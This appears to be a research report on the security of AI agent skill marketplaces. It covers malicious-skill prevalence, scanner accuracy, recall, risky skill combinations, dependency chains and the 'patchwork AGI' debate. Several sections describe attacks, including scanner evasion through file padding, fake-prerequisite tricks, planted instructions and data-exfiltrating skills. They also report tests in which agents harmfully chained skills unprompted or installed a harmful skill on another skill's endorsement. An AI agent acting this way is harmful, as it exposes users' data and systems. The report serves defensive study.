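| Koi, early February | 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious skills | 11.9% |
| Koi, February 16 | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | Malicious skills | 7.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 in two registries | Malicious behaviour, confirmed by running the skill | 0.16% |
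| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 in seven registries | Malicious skills, confirmed by reviewers | 0.27% |
| OpenClaw, June | 67,453 on ClawHub | Skills that its own review judged malicious | 0.31% |

Much of the variation in estimates of unsafe skills comes from how "unsafe" is defined. Code that reads a password from the computer's settings may be theft, a mistake or normal practice, and the 26.1% figure includes all three.

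The figures also depend on when and where the skills were counted. Koi made its first count during an attack, before ClawHub had any scanning, and its second only nine days after OpenClaw announced the VirusTotal scans. OpenClaw's June figure comes from the same marketplace after months of removals. ClawHub also attracted more attackers than other registries. It supplied less than a quarter of Wang and colleagues' listings but 230 of the 400 confirmed malicious skills.

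Copies inflate some counts of malicious skills. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 malicious skills that ClawHub had deleted, but only 100 remained after they removed exact duplicates. At that ratio, Koi's count of 341 would shrink to fewer than 60 distinct skills. The larger number matters more to a user browsing the marketplace, because each copy is another chance to install the malware.

The lowest figure is probably too low. Liu and colleagues ran each skill for no more than 60 seconds at a time, and they call their count of 157 a lower bound. They reviewed 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills that the test had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks, which suggests the test missed about 80 in all. Another 93.2% contained code that waited for a trigger the test never supplied, so the test could not show what that code would do. Even if the true rate were several times higher, deliberate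 attacks would still be far less common than careless mistakes.

### Why scanners raise so many false alarms

Malicious skills are so rare that even a good scanner will mostly flag harmless ones. If p is the share of skills that are malicious, r the share of malicious skills that the scanner catches, and f the share of harmless skills that it wrongly flags, then the share of its alarms that are correct is:

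pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Wang and colleagues tested several scanners on 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills. Cisco's scanner caught 96% of the malicious skills it classified, but also flagged 23% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if it checked 100,000 skills and 300 were malicious, it would catch 288 of them and raise about 22,900 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 80 would be correct.

The test probably overstates how often scanners flag harmless skills, because the harmless skills in it may look riskier than most. Wang and colleagues' own scanner wrongly flagged 5% of them. In the seven registries, only 220 of the skills it flagged were unconfirmed, about 0.15% of all those scanned.

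*Context Matters* (2026) argues that scanners over-report because they judge a skill without looking at the repository it came from. A skill that restarts servers and reads login details looks dangerous by itself, but less so in the repository of a well-established server-management program. For each high-risk alert, the researchers check whether the skill's stated purpose fits the surrounding code and documentation, then combine this with the project's age, activity, size and popularity into a score. A low score means the repository does little to explain the suspicious behaviour.

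Many of the false alarms from Wang and colleagues' scanner came from skills that installed software from the internet or logged in to outside services. The false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 49% when they removed the part of the scanner that uses a language model to judge operations in context.

Context can also mislead, since an attacker could copy a respectable project or take over an old one. Popularity is weak evidence of safety too. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 90% of ClawHub's most popular skills failed its audit. However, a skill failed if any single check blocked it, and the failure rate depends heavily on how strict the audit is.

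### Publisher identity

Knowing who published a skill helps most with repeat offenders. If ClawHub links 314 malicious skills to one account, it can ban the account and remove them all. Identity checks can also expose a stranger posing as a known company, much as the MCP Registry's namespace rules do for tool servers. Since June, each skill on ClawHub has had a card that records its publisher and source, and OpenClaw verifies these details instead of relying on the publisher's description.

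Identity checks don't show whether a new publisher is malicious. An attacker can open an account, wait a week and publish. A higher minimum account age would slow attackers down, but it would also keep out honest first-time authors, whom an open marketplace is largely meant to serve. A verified name also doesn't help if someone steals the publisher's password, or if the publisher is honest but careless.

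### Scanning before and after listing

Under the February system, ClawHub computed a digest of each skill's files and looked it up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal had no earlier result, ClawHub uploaded the whole skill, and a language model summarised what the skill would do. ClawHub approved skills judged benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It repeated the scan every day, which can catch malware that nobody recognised at first.

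This system caught known malware well, but OpenClaw said in its announcement that harmful instructions written in plain language could get through. The scan also ran after publication, so a malicious skill could be available for a short time before the scan finished. Since June, skills have had to pass the checks before ClawHub lists them.

The June system combines three scanners, from OpenClaw, VirusTotal and NVIDIA. An AI agent reads their results along with the publisher's history and gives the final verdict. Of the 67,453 skills, NVIDIA's scanner flagged 48.7%, VirusTotal's 7.7% and OpenClaw's own 6.6%, but all three flagged only 0.7%. OpenClaw attributes the disagreement to the scanners' different purposes, since NVIDIA's looks for risky behaviour in general and VirusTotal's looks for malware.

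The agent judged 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of those, and NVIDIA's scanner had flagged 14. The agent had read both scanners' results before deciding, so this is not an independent test of them. It also judged 25,504 skills suspicious, or 38% of the total, so that label gives users little help in choosing.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub between February and May and found five malicious skills that nobody had blocked. One carried 22 megabytes of filler, which made it too large for many scanners to process. Two others used the same fake-prerequisite trick as ClawHavoc, three months after Koi had described it. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

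People could review the skills that scanners rate as most suspicious. *SkillScreen* (2026) scores each skill's text and sends those with high scores to a human reviewer. Unlike a code scanner, it cannot detect behaviour that exists only in the bundled scripts. Human review is also slow. At ten minutes each, ClawHub's 25,504 suspicious skills would take one person about 4,250 hours, or two years of full-time work.

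### Pinned versions

Pinning means fixing an installation to one version, usually by recording its digest. If an attacker takes over an author's account and publishes a harmful update, users who pinned the old version are safe from it until they upgrade. Pinning also ensures that a company's agents use the same files the company reviewed.

Pinning a version offers no protection if the first version was malicious, and it can keep a faulty version in use. For example, if the author of the incident-report skill discovers that version 1.2 exposes a password and fixes this in version 1.3, everyone who pinned 1.2 keeps the fault until they review and install the new version.

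Pinning also fails when a skill fetches part of its content from the internet. One of the five skills Unit 42 found gave financial advice, and on every use it downloaded a list of about 60 products with links that earned money for its publisher. The publisher could alter the agent's recommendations at any time without changing the skill or its digest. Skills written in good faith can have a similar weakness. Five of the 41 vulnerabilities described in *Scan Before You Install* let an outside source plant instructions that the agent followed in later sessions.

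### Permission limits

A harness can limit what an agent is able to do, whatever a skill asks for. Badhe and colleagues express this as a condition for activating a skill:

Tₛ ⊆ T(permitted)

Every tool a skill declares must be permitted in the current situation. A weather skill would have no access to saved passwords, even if every scanner had passed it. But a malicious author can leave a tool out of the declaration, so the harness also has to enforce the limit whenever the agent acts.

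NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a system that applies privacy and security rules, though NVIDIA still describes it as an early preview. OpenClaw has also added a mode that automatically decides whether to approve commands.

Permission limits miss harm that uses only the permissions a task requires. Liu and colleagues found an email skill that secretly copied every message to an attacker. An email skill needs permission to send email, so to prevent this the harness would also have to restrict the recipients. The financial-advice skill needed only to read a web page and talk to the user. Limits on individual skills may also miss harm that arises only when several skills act together. Tight limits also make agents less useful, and users who have to approve every command may stop reading them.

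### Removal and recall

Removing a listing prevents new downloads from that page but does not delete the original files, which are mainly stored on GitHub and only indexed by the registries. Both registries removed all 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues reported, but Wang and colleagues could still retrieve 57 of them for their own study. Other authors may also have republished a skill under new names, as they often do on public marketplaces.

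Copies that people have already installed are a harder problem, because they still work after a registry delists the skill. Suppose 5,000 users install a malicious skill before it is delisted. If 10% of the remaining users hear about the problem and delete their copy each week, about 1,740 copies would still be in use after ten weeks.

In its February announcement, OpenClaw described how it would block downloads but did not mention copies already on users' computers. Koi released a free tool that checks installed skills against its list of malicious ones, but people have to know about it. The tool is also a ClawHub skill itself, which is a drawback because Koi later found malicious skills on ClawHub posing as security scanners.

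A harness could do better by checking a list of recalled digests whenever it starts. If 90% of the 5,000 computers started OpenClaw within a week, only 500 would still have a working copy of the skill. The check would miss any copy that a user had edited, because even a small change produces a different digest. It would also give whoever controls the list the power to disable skills on other people's computers, which some users of a self-hosted agent would dislike. In a company that provisions skills centrally, an administrator already has much of this power.

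Recall works differently if the same 5,000 users rely on a remote service instead:

| | Skill copied to 5,000 computers | Remote service with 5,000 users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The registry removes the listing | All copies keep working | All existing connections keep working |
| An honest maker acts | It can publish a warning or a new version, which users must install | It can fix the service or switch it off for everyone |
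| The maker is the attacker | Users or their harnesses must remove each copy | Users must disconnect, or a hosting company must shut the service down |

The service is much easier to recall, but only if its operator is honest. Otherwise, users depend on someone else to stop it, which can take a long time. For example, many malicious skills download their malware from an attacker's server. Shutting down that server would stop all 5,000 copies from fetching anything more, but Unit 42 found that one server used in the ClawHavoc campaign was still active more than three months after its disclosure.

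Recall also does not undo harm already done. Unit 42 describes skills disguised as automatic updaters that scheduled a separate task on the computer, which kept running after the user deleted the skill. A password stolen through a skill or a service remains usable until its owner changes it. Owners need to know they were affected, but a registry can notify them directly only if it recorded who installed the skill and how to reach them.

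## Skills in combination: shared permissions and dependencies

ClawHub's scanners mostly check each skill separately, but an agent can use all its installed skills in one session. Suppose a user has one skill that summarises expense records on their computer and never uses the network, and another that posts updates to a project website and never opens the user's files. An agent with both can read a salary list and post it online, either by mistake or because it follows instructions planted in a web page.

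Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how common such pairs are on ClawHub. They sorted what skills can do into eight capabilities: reading files, writing files, making outgoing network connections, accepting incoming ones, reading environment settings, starting other programs, using credentials and collecting system information. A pair of skills has the union of its members' capabilities:

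Cap(A, B) = Cap(A) ∪ Cap(B)

The pair breaks a rule if this union contains every capability in a forbidden combination F, that is, if F ⊆ Cap(A, B). In the example, Cap(A) = {read files}, Cap(B) = {connect out} and F = {read files, connect out}, so the pair breaks the rule even though neither skill does alone.

### How many pairs break a rule

The researchers tried to download 5,128 ClawHub skills and obtained 1,520. A program assigned capabilities to each skill by searching its text and code for telltale patterns. By these labels, 869 skills broke a rule on their own. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs, and 47,075 of those (22.25%) broke at least one of ten rules:

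| Feared outcome | Forbidden combination | Flagged pairs | Upheld on review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sending private files out | Read files, connect out | 33,708 | 2 of 20 |
| Sending environment settings out | Read settings, connect out | 17,808 | 5 of 20 |
| Stealing credentials | Use credentials, connect out | 13,568 | 5 of 20 |
| Stealing files and credentials together | Use credentials, read files, connect out | 6,996 | 5 of 20 |
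| Sending out details of the computer | Collect system information, connect out | 2,968 | 3 of 20 |
| Gaining extra permissions | Read settings, start programs | 1,176 | 9 of 20 |
| Leaving a hidden way back in | Write files, start programs | 1,022 | 5 of 20 |
| Downloading and running malware | Connect out, write files, start programs | 797 | 2 of 20 |
| Spreading to other systems | Use credentials, connect out, start programs | 779 | 2 of 20 |
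| Giving an outsider remote control | Accept connections, start programs | 56 | 1 of 20 |

A pair can appear in several rows. The last column comes from a review of 200 matches, which was needed because the program makes crude mistakes, such as treating the phrase "no API keys needed" as evidence that a skill uses credentials. Two language models assessed each match, and a person then decided whether the risk was plausible.

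The reviewer upheld 18.2% of matches, weighted by how often each rule applied, with a margin of error from 11% to 27%. If that share also holds for whole pairs, about 4% of all pairs are a real risk. The estimate depends heavily on the top row, which accounts for 43% of all matches. Two more upheld cases there would have raised the overall share from 18% to about 22%. Only one reviewer judged the cases, and they saw the models' opinions first.

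The share of flagged pairs also depends on the rules, falling from 22.25% to 12.46% without the rule in the top row. The incident-report skill would break that rule by itself, because it reads attachments and sends them to the reporting system, as its users want. Reviewers can therefore use a list of forbidden combinations to decide what to check, but it would be a poor basis for banning skills.

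### From 20 skills to 190 pairs

An agent with n skills has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of skills, so 20 skills make 190 pairs and 50 make 1,225. If someone picked 20 of the individually acceptable skills at random, about 42 of the 190 pairs would break a rule, and about eight would be a real risk at the 4% rate. Users don't choose skills at random, so their counts could be higher or lower. Twenty skills also make 1,140 groups of three and more than a million subsets.

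A program can still check simple rules quickly. Wang and colleagues built a checker that takes less than a millisecond to add a new skill's capabilities to those already installed and compare the total with the ten forbidden combinations. It doesn't need to examine every subset of skills, because each forbidden combination of three capabilities contains a forbidden pair. Any set of skills that breaks a rule therefore includes one or two skills that break a rule by themselves. The growth in combinations matters much more when a test requires running the agent.

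### When one skill's output feeds another

An agent's abilities can also exceed the union of what its skills do separately. Suppose one skill finds the folder that holds a company's payroll, and another makes any named folder public. Together they can publish the payroll, which neither could do alone. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, represents this with a rule that needs two capabilities, u₁ and u₂, to produce a forbidden one, f. If cl(X) is everything reachable from a set of capabilities X, then:

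cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Each part passes a check for f, but the combination fails. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known of such cases for decades, but the proof makes precise why checking parts separately cannot guarantee that the whole is safe. A program can compute cl(X) quickly from a list of all such rules, but for skills written in prose, someone would first have to work out the rules.

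*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents make these connections, which the proof does not show. In each of its 150 simulated cases, one skill could find a target, such as a file or device, and another could act on it. When the request did not tell agents to chain the skills harmfully, they still did so in an average of 33.6% of attempts across nine models. The rate ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek V4.

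With only one skill available, the rate was close to zero. The test design partly explains this contrast, because an attempt counted as harmful only if the agent acted on a target that the other skill was meant to find. The differences between models are more informative because every model faced the same cases.

Xie and colleagues also tested whether approval from one skill carries over to another decision. Agents installed a harmful skill in 1.1% of attempts by default, but in 83.9% after a security-review skill had endorsed it. Claude Opus 4.5 installed it every time after an endorsement, although it had never chained the skills in the other test. The tests used mock environments built to expose such failures, so the rates don't apply to everyday use.

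Sometimes the skills contribute little to the harm. Wang and colleagues gave six models an explicit request to download and run a program, and varied only the installed skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills and in 11 of 18 with a pair of skills that broke the malware rule. They didn't need the skills to suggest the action because the request already did. To show that a combination of skills causes harm, a test has to include runs without that combination.

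### Skills that replace one another

Two safe skills can also conflict because they do the same job. In one case, a project's skill for saving handoff notes forbade any change to the project's Git history. When a similar skill was also installed, Claude Haiku 4.5 used that one instead and finished the task, but broke the project's rule by committing the work to Git.

In *One Skill Too Many*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied skills in 20,947 public repositories. They estimate that nearly one in four installed skills does the same job as another skill installed alongside it. They then tested 312 pairs of similar skills with three Claude models, including pairs already installed together and pairs a user could plausibly combine. Adding the similar skill reduced use of the original by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 points for an unrelated skill.

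Agents met fewer of the requirements found only in the original skill, a drop of 5.6 points. Task completion did not fall, so an ordinary pass-or-fail benchmark would have missed this problem. The similar skill completely replaced the original in 113 runs, and only one of those runs ended with a reply that named the skill the agent had used.

An agent that loads two skills does not necessarily follow both. *One Skill Takes Over* (2026) describes a model that had two skills for writing commit messages (short descriptions of changes to code). The model followed all six rules of one skill. It ignored the other skill's rules, even the compatible ones, except for one rule that both skills shared. After the researchers merged the two skills into one file, the same model followed the rules of both.

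The combined effect of several conflicts is also hard to predict from separate tests. *SkillFusion* (2026) measured success on 164 programming tasks with direct conflicts, repeated instructions and competing preferences. Success was 82.3% with a single skill and 63.1% with all three problems present. This 19.2-point drop was smaller than the sum of the separate drops, which was 21.9 points.

### Dependencies hidden in the text

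A user who installs one skill may also rely on components that other people made. The incident-report skill might have the agent install a Python package, call a tool server and then use a translation skill, which needs packages of its own. Because there is no standard field for listing these dependencies, they are scattered through the instructions and scripts.

Jia and colleagues built a program to extract skills' dependencies from 1,434,046 SkillsMP records. It first collects possible dependencies from the labelled fields, prose and code in a SKILL.md file. It uses context to distinguish real requirements from examples, and sorts the confirmed ones into skills, software packages and outside services. Then it looks up each skill and package, finds its dependencies and repeats the process. If it returns to a skill it has visited, it stops following that path.

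Two researchers labelled 500 skills by hand to test the program. It found 98% of the dependencies they identified, and 92% of those it reported were correct. It was almost as accurate on 100 more complex chains of skills.

Of all the skills, 36.6% had at least one direct dependency. About 22% used outside services, 15% used packages and 9% used other skills. Only 1.4% had a labelled field that could list dependencies, so a registry that read only those fields would miss most dependencies.

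Most skills with dependencies have few indirect ones, but some have a great many. The median skill has one indirect dependency for every two direct ones, while the top 1% have at least 130 for every direct one. The skill windows-95-web-designer depends directly on three other skills and no packages, but those three skills bring in 1,754 packages. Many skills also depend on each other in loops. In one suite for Bitcoin custody, 140 skills refer to one another, so reviewing any of them properly means reviewing the whole group.

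#### A few widely shared components

The 20 most reused skills receive 14.1% of all links between skills, and the 20 most reused packages receive about 8.8% of package links. Jia and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every component has equally many links and approaches 1 when a few have nearly all of them. It was 0.925 for skills and 0.944 for packages, compared with 0.87 for the npm package store. Even with this concentration, most links go to components outside the top 20.

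A shared component can spread a fault to skills that never mention it. For example, 1,495 skills directly require a file-deletion package called rimraf, and another 5,160 inherit it from other skills. Attackers had compromised another package, Axios, which 3,413 skills depend on, and 98% of these inherited it. Many installation instructions don't specify a version, so the agent installs whichever one is available at the time. If that version is bad, every skill in the chain can receive it.

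Known malicious skills also persist through these links. The study found copies of one, clawhub1, in a collection of skills, so any skill that depends on the collection could reach it. Publicly reported malicious skills reached 194 records, 26 of them only through dependencies. That is about 0.014% of the 1.4 million records, and even the Axios figure is only about 0.24%.

These counts measure exposure rather than harm. They include optional dependencies that an agent may never use, and a link to Axios does not mean anyone installed the compromised version. Still, users cannot judge this exposure by reading only the skill they are installing.

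### Testing what actually runs

A registry that checks skills one at a time does not test the combination of model and skills that a user runs, and neither does a developer that tests a model before users add skills. In SkillsBench, for example, agents could do four of the tasks only when they had skills, so a test of the model alone would have missed that ability.

Whether a single skill is judged safe also depends on the model and harness running it. *SkillAudit* (2026) tested the same suspected faults with different models and confirmed 46% of the high-severity ones with GPT-5.4 but only 18% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused more of the risky operations. A registry's safety label should therefore specify the model and harness it applies to.

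*SkillSentry* (2026) tests the safety of one skill at a time, using the same comparison as SkillsBench, with and without the skill. A company could keep its other skills installed in both conditions to find out what a new skill changes in its own system.

The cost depends on how many combinations it tries. Yan and colleagues' 6,368 runs took 542 hours of agent time and cost about $5,550, or roughly $0.87 each. At that price, with three runs per test, the costs would be:

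| What to test | Runs | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One installed set of 20 skills, on 100 routine tasks | 300 | $260 |
| Each of its 190 pairs, on one task | 570 | $500 |
| Each of the 211,575 pairs from ClawHub, on one task | 634,725 | $550,000 |
| Every group of three from the same 651 skills, on one task | 137 million | $120 million |

These figures leave out the work of writing the tasks and checking the results. Testing a whole installed set takes few runs because it skips combinations that nobody uses. If a run fails, the tester can remove half the skills and try again to find the cause. The result becomes less reliable as soon as the user adds or updates anything, so the company would need to repeat at least the most important tasks.

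Registry operators can test popular bundles, even though they cannot inspect every private installation. One set of tests for the Feishu skills, which people seem to install together, could serve roughly 720,000 installations. Jia and colleagues recommend that registries treat each group of interdependent skills as a unit and require a list of each skill's dependencies. They also propose a record of exact versions and an audit command that warns users about known faults anywhere in the dependency chain. These measures would let people reinstall and retest the same system.

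Testing cannot cover every combination, so the harness also needs to control what happens during a session. Wang and colleagues suggest asking the user before data moves from a file-reading skill to an unrelated one that uses the network. For the incident-report skill, an administrator could approve the reporting system as a destination in advance and block others. This would work whichever skills were installed, but the harness would have to track private information even after the agent summarised or reworded it.

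## The patchwork AGI hypothesis: treating the ecosystem as the unit

Skills can combine within one agent's session, and agents can combine by handing each other parts of a task. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that enough agents working together this way could amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any task humans routinely perform. The paper calls this patchwork AGI. It warns that most safety research assumes a single system, which its developer can test before release. If general ability arose in a network of agents from many companies, no one company could run that test. The paper describes this scenario as highly plausible, but its proposals concern a future large-scale network, not today's agents.

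### From uneven skills to a general network

The argument starts from the uneven abilities of current AI. A model may solve doctoral-level problems and still make mistakes on easy ones. Developers increase this unevenness when they build a harness for one field, because tools and fixed steps that help there can hurt performance elsewhere. Over time, this produces a population of agents with complementary strengths.

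Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. Agent A receives the request and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and Agent D runs code to analyse the trend. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. In the example, none of the agents could have produced this financial analysis alone.

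To do this on a large scale, agents must be able to find each other and exchange work. The paper gives this role to shared protocols such as MCP and Agent2Agent, which agents use to communicate with each other. Such standards might matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. Agents could also work without a coordinator, borrowing each other's skills directly or buying them, if repositories of agents and tools make those skills easy to find.

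The density of the network depends on how much money and effort each connection takes. A thousand agents form 499,500 possible pairs, but a connection is worth making only if it saves more than it takes to set up, pay for and check. Tomašev and colleagues compare this with electricity and computing, where firms first spent heavily on reorganising, measured productivity dipped, and the large gains came later. They warn that if standards bring the cost of connecting agents close to zero, the network could grow faster than anyone builds safeguards for it. General ability might then accumulate slowly, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator, an agent that divides up tasks and assigns the parts.

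Registries have so far made skills and tools easy to publish, but finding and checking them is still hard. Searches miss many suitable skills, and few organisations had published ARD catalogues by July. A network this sparse should delay patchwork AGI, by the paper's reasoning.

### The debt to Drexler

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as a precedent. His model, Comprehensive AI Services, consists of many services that each perform a bounded task, including developing new services. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler said that the "C" in the name does the work of the "G" in AGI. The collection is general because, for any task, some service can either do it or build another service that can.

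Drexler pictured tasks as points in a space with many dimensions, where similar tasks lie close together. Each service is a tile covering the tasks it can do, and the gaps between tiles are tasks that no service can do yet. To match a task to a service, a program could represent each as a list of numbers, q for the task and k for the service, and choose the service with the highest cosine similarity:

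sim(q, k) = (q · k) / (‖q‖ ‖k‖)

Registries that search by meaning work in much the same way. If nothing in the registry covers a task, a slower and more expensive service creates something for it, as when SkillClaw writes a new skill.

Drexler also explained the advantage of pooling experience. N agents gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one agent would need, and the cost of learning per agent falls in the same proportion. If developers promptly correct the cause of each new error, any one agent's chance of encountering that error is at most 1/N. His example was self-driving cars, where one company collects experience from the whole fleet, tests the improved software and sends it to every car. A public registry instead depends on strangers to publish what they have learned and on other agents to find it, so its users get less than the full N-fold benefit.

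Drexler expected people to guide the development of services, and he thought this would make self-improving AGI agents unnecessary. Tomašev and colleagues instead worry that a network could become general without anyone planning it, and perhaps without anyone noticing.

Drexler's services were also narrow. In 2019, separate networks recognised faces, translated text and played Go. Today's agents run on language models that can attempt most kinds of office work before they load any skill. *AGIs as collectives* describes a group whose members start out much alike, are each generally intelligent, and can swap roles. They depend on each other less than Drexler's services do. A thousand copies of one model that share a skill library are closer to this group than to Drexler's services.

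Some of the disagreement is about what "general intelligence" means. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that an "archipelago" of specialised experts would qualify, because human intelligence is also mostly narrow expertise. Even if that is right, the experts still have to cover enough tasks between them, and each task has to reach the right expert.

### Three claims about growth in the ecosystem

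The claim that capability now grows in the ecosystem can mean at least three things. Let A(m, L) be the set of tasks that an agent with model m and library L can do reliably.

| Claim | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Reach: an agent's ability depends on the library it can use | A(m, L) contains tasks that are missing from A(m, ∅), where ∅ is an empty library |
| Growth between releases: agents improve through the library while the model stays the same | A(m, L₂) contains tasks that are missing from A(m, L₁), where L₂ is a later version of L₁ |
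| Network ability: a group can do what no member can | The group does a task outside A(mᵢ, L) for every member i, even when L is everything the whole group has |

Registries bear directly on reach, and the evidence for it is good, including the four SkillsBench tasks that agents could do only with skills.

Registries also affect how capabilities grow between model releases, since they can deliver a better skill the day someone writes it. In *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) predict that the next generation of AI will continually turn its working experience into reusable skills. SkillsVote and Skill∞ did this with fixed models, but both had access to test results that ordinary users lack. Most skills on public marketplaces change little after publication, so an agent that relies on these marketplaces may gain more from new skills than from updates to existing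 ones.

The financial report example mainly illustrates reach rather than network ability. Agents B, C and D differ in their tools: a search service, a document parser and a way to run code. If Agent A installed all three, it could probably write the report alone. A registry makes installing them easier, so sharing tools can remove the need for a network.

Tomašev and colleagues list constrained tool access, short context windows and specialised training as limits that a group of agents can get around. A registry can ease the first. It helps less with the other two, because a skill cannot enlarge a model's context window or transfer what another model learned in training. Private information is another reason for agents to work together. Two companies' agents might negotiate a delivery, each knowing only its own firm's costs, and no registry could properly give one agent both sets of figures.

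#### The value of different methods

*Position* (2026) makes a mathematical case for systems of specialised agents. It starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method can be best on every conceivable problem. But the theorem counts all possible problems equally, including many meaningless ones, so it does not rule out a single model that does well on the tasks people care about. *Position* narrows its aim to tasks in the human world, so the rest of its argument depends on whether those tasks split into parts that different agents do better.

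Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, offer a different reason to prefer groups. They cite a result by Hong and Page that, on sufficiently difficult problems, a group with varied methods can be expected to beat a group of the best individual problem solvers. When one member's method stalls, another's can continue. Varied groups also keep unpopular ideas alive longer. For decades, for example, most researchers blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, partly because an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. The few who kept looking eventually showed that bacteria were responsible.

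A shared skill can remove this variety. If a thousand research agents had loaded a highly rated ulcer skill in 1960, all of them would have investigated acid. The company wants incident reports filed uniformly, but a registry of research skills might do better to show rival methods side by side than to rank one first. Singer and Garzino Demo's examples come from human science, and copies of one model may approach problems too similarly to benefit in the same way.

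### When a shared skill pays off

Drexler's 1/N assumes that every agent gets the improvement and that the improvement is sound. A simple model drops both assumptions. The model is not from the literature, and all its figures are invented for illustration.

Suppose N deployments could use a skill that costs V to write and check. A share p of them find the skill and gain b each. The skill misleads a share h, and each of those loses d. The net value is then:

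N(pb − hd) − V

Let V be $1,000, b be $10 of saved time and d be the $100 it costs to trace and refile a lost report.

| Share that gain (p) | Share misled (h) | Net value, 1,000 deployments | Net value, 100,000 deployments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0% | $4,000 | $499,000 |
| 50% | 1% | $3,000 | $399,000 |
| 50% | 5% | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| 10% | 0% | $0 | $99,000 |
| 10% | 1% | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
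| 10% | 5% | −$5,000 | −$401,000 |

A larger audience helps only if pb is greater than hd. When half of the deployments benefit, the skill can mislead almost 5% of all deployments before it stops being worth sharing at any scale. When only 10% benefit, that limit falls to 1%. Wider distribution spreads the effort of writing the skill over more users as long as the skill stays below the limit, but above it each new user adds to the loss.

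Under this model, checking also makes more sense for a registry than for a single user. Suppose another $1,000 of testing would reduce h from 5% to 1%, saving an average of $4 per deployment. The testing would pay for itself only with more than 250 deployments, so it would be worthwhile for a registry serving thousands but not for a team of 20.

Nothing in the formula compounds, because the value rises only in proportion to N. For growth to feed on itself, the gains from one skill have to pay for others. If users spend a share r of their gains on writing more skills of the same quality, each skill funds R new ones:

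R = rN(pb − hd) / V

With 1,000 deployments, p at 50% and h at 1%, a skill brings in $4,000 before its own cost is subtracted. If users reinvest 10% of that, R is 0.4, and one skill leads to about 0.7 further skills in total. If they reinvest 30%, R is 1.2, and each round of new skills is 20% larger than the last.

That growth can stop on its own. A bigger library is harder to search, and if p falls from 50% to 30%, R drops to 0.6 even at the higher rate of reinvestment. The gain b is also likely to shrink once people have written skills for the most valuable tasks. The rapid growth in marketplace listings does not show that R is above one, because the listings include copies and unused skills.

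### The case for better models

Every user who switches to a new model gets its improvements without any search, even on tasks for which nobody has written a skill. In the terms used above, p is close to 100%. If models improve quickly enough, the library could be a minor source of progress.

They have improved quickly. Tomašev and colleagues supported their picture of patchy skills with the remark that most models' time horizon on software tasks was below three hours. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes about half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports the estimates by METR, an organisation that evaluates models:

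| Model | Release | Time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last estimate is very uncertain (5 to 66 hours) because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. But even five hours is well past the paper's figure. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

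Progress may even have sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses a METR investigation of Anthropic that found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

#### Skills that the next model already knows

Skills may also become redundant if better models learn their contents in training. A public SKILL.md file is ordinary text, which developers can add to their training data. They can also train on records of agents that used the skill successfully. Zhang and colleagues describe a general shift in agent training towards such records of situations, actions and results.

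Suppose a skill is worth b during the life of the current model, and each new model removes a share a of whatever benefit is left. Over all future models, the skill is worth:

b + b(1 − a) + b(1 − a)² + … = b/a

If each release absorbs half of the remaining benefit, the skill is worth 2b in total. If each release absorbs only 5%, it is worth 20b, unless its subject changes first. General advice on testing software is probably closer to the first case. The department codes in the incident-report skill are closer to the second, because they are private and a model cannot infer them. SkillsBench's comparisons of successive models have not settled how fast absorption happens in practice.

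#### One agent instead of many

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, objected to Drexler's version of the idea, and most of his points also apply to the patchwork. He doubted that complex tasks divide neatly. His example was writing the critique itself, which required him to keep his whole impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

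He also expected many services to need the same underlying abilities, so developers would find it more efficient to build those abilities once, in a single system that could learn new tasks quickly. Language models have since largely confirmed this, and they are why a short text file is enough to prepare an agent for a new job.

Another objection is that the coordinator might itself have to be generally intelligent, because combining many specialised modules to handle any new task requires a broad understanding of the world. To produce the financial report, Agent A has to know what a sound analysis contains, which filings matter and whether the other agents' results make sense. An agent that could do this in every field would already be close to AGI, and the other agents would mainly be its tools. Tomašev and colleagues partly reply that a patchwork might arise without a central orchestrator,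 but they do not show how such a network would manage a task that no agent in it understands as a whole.

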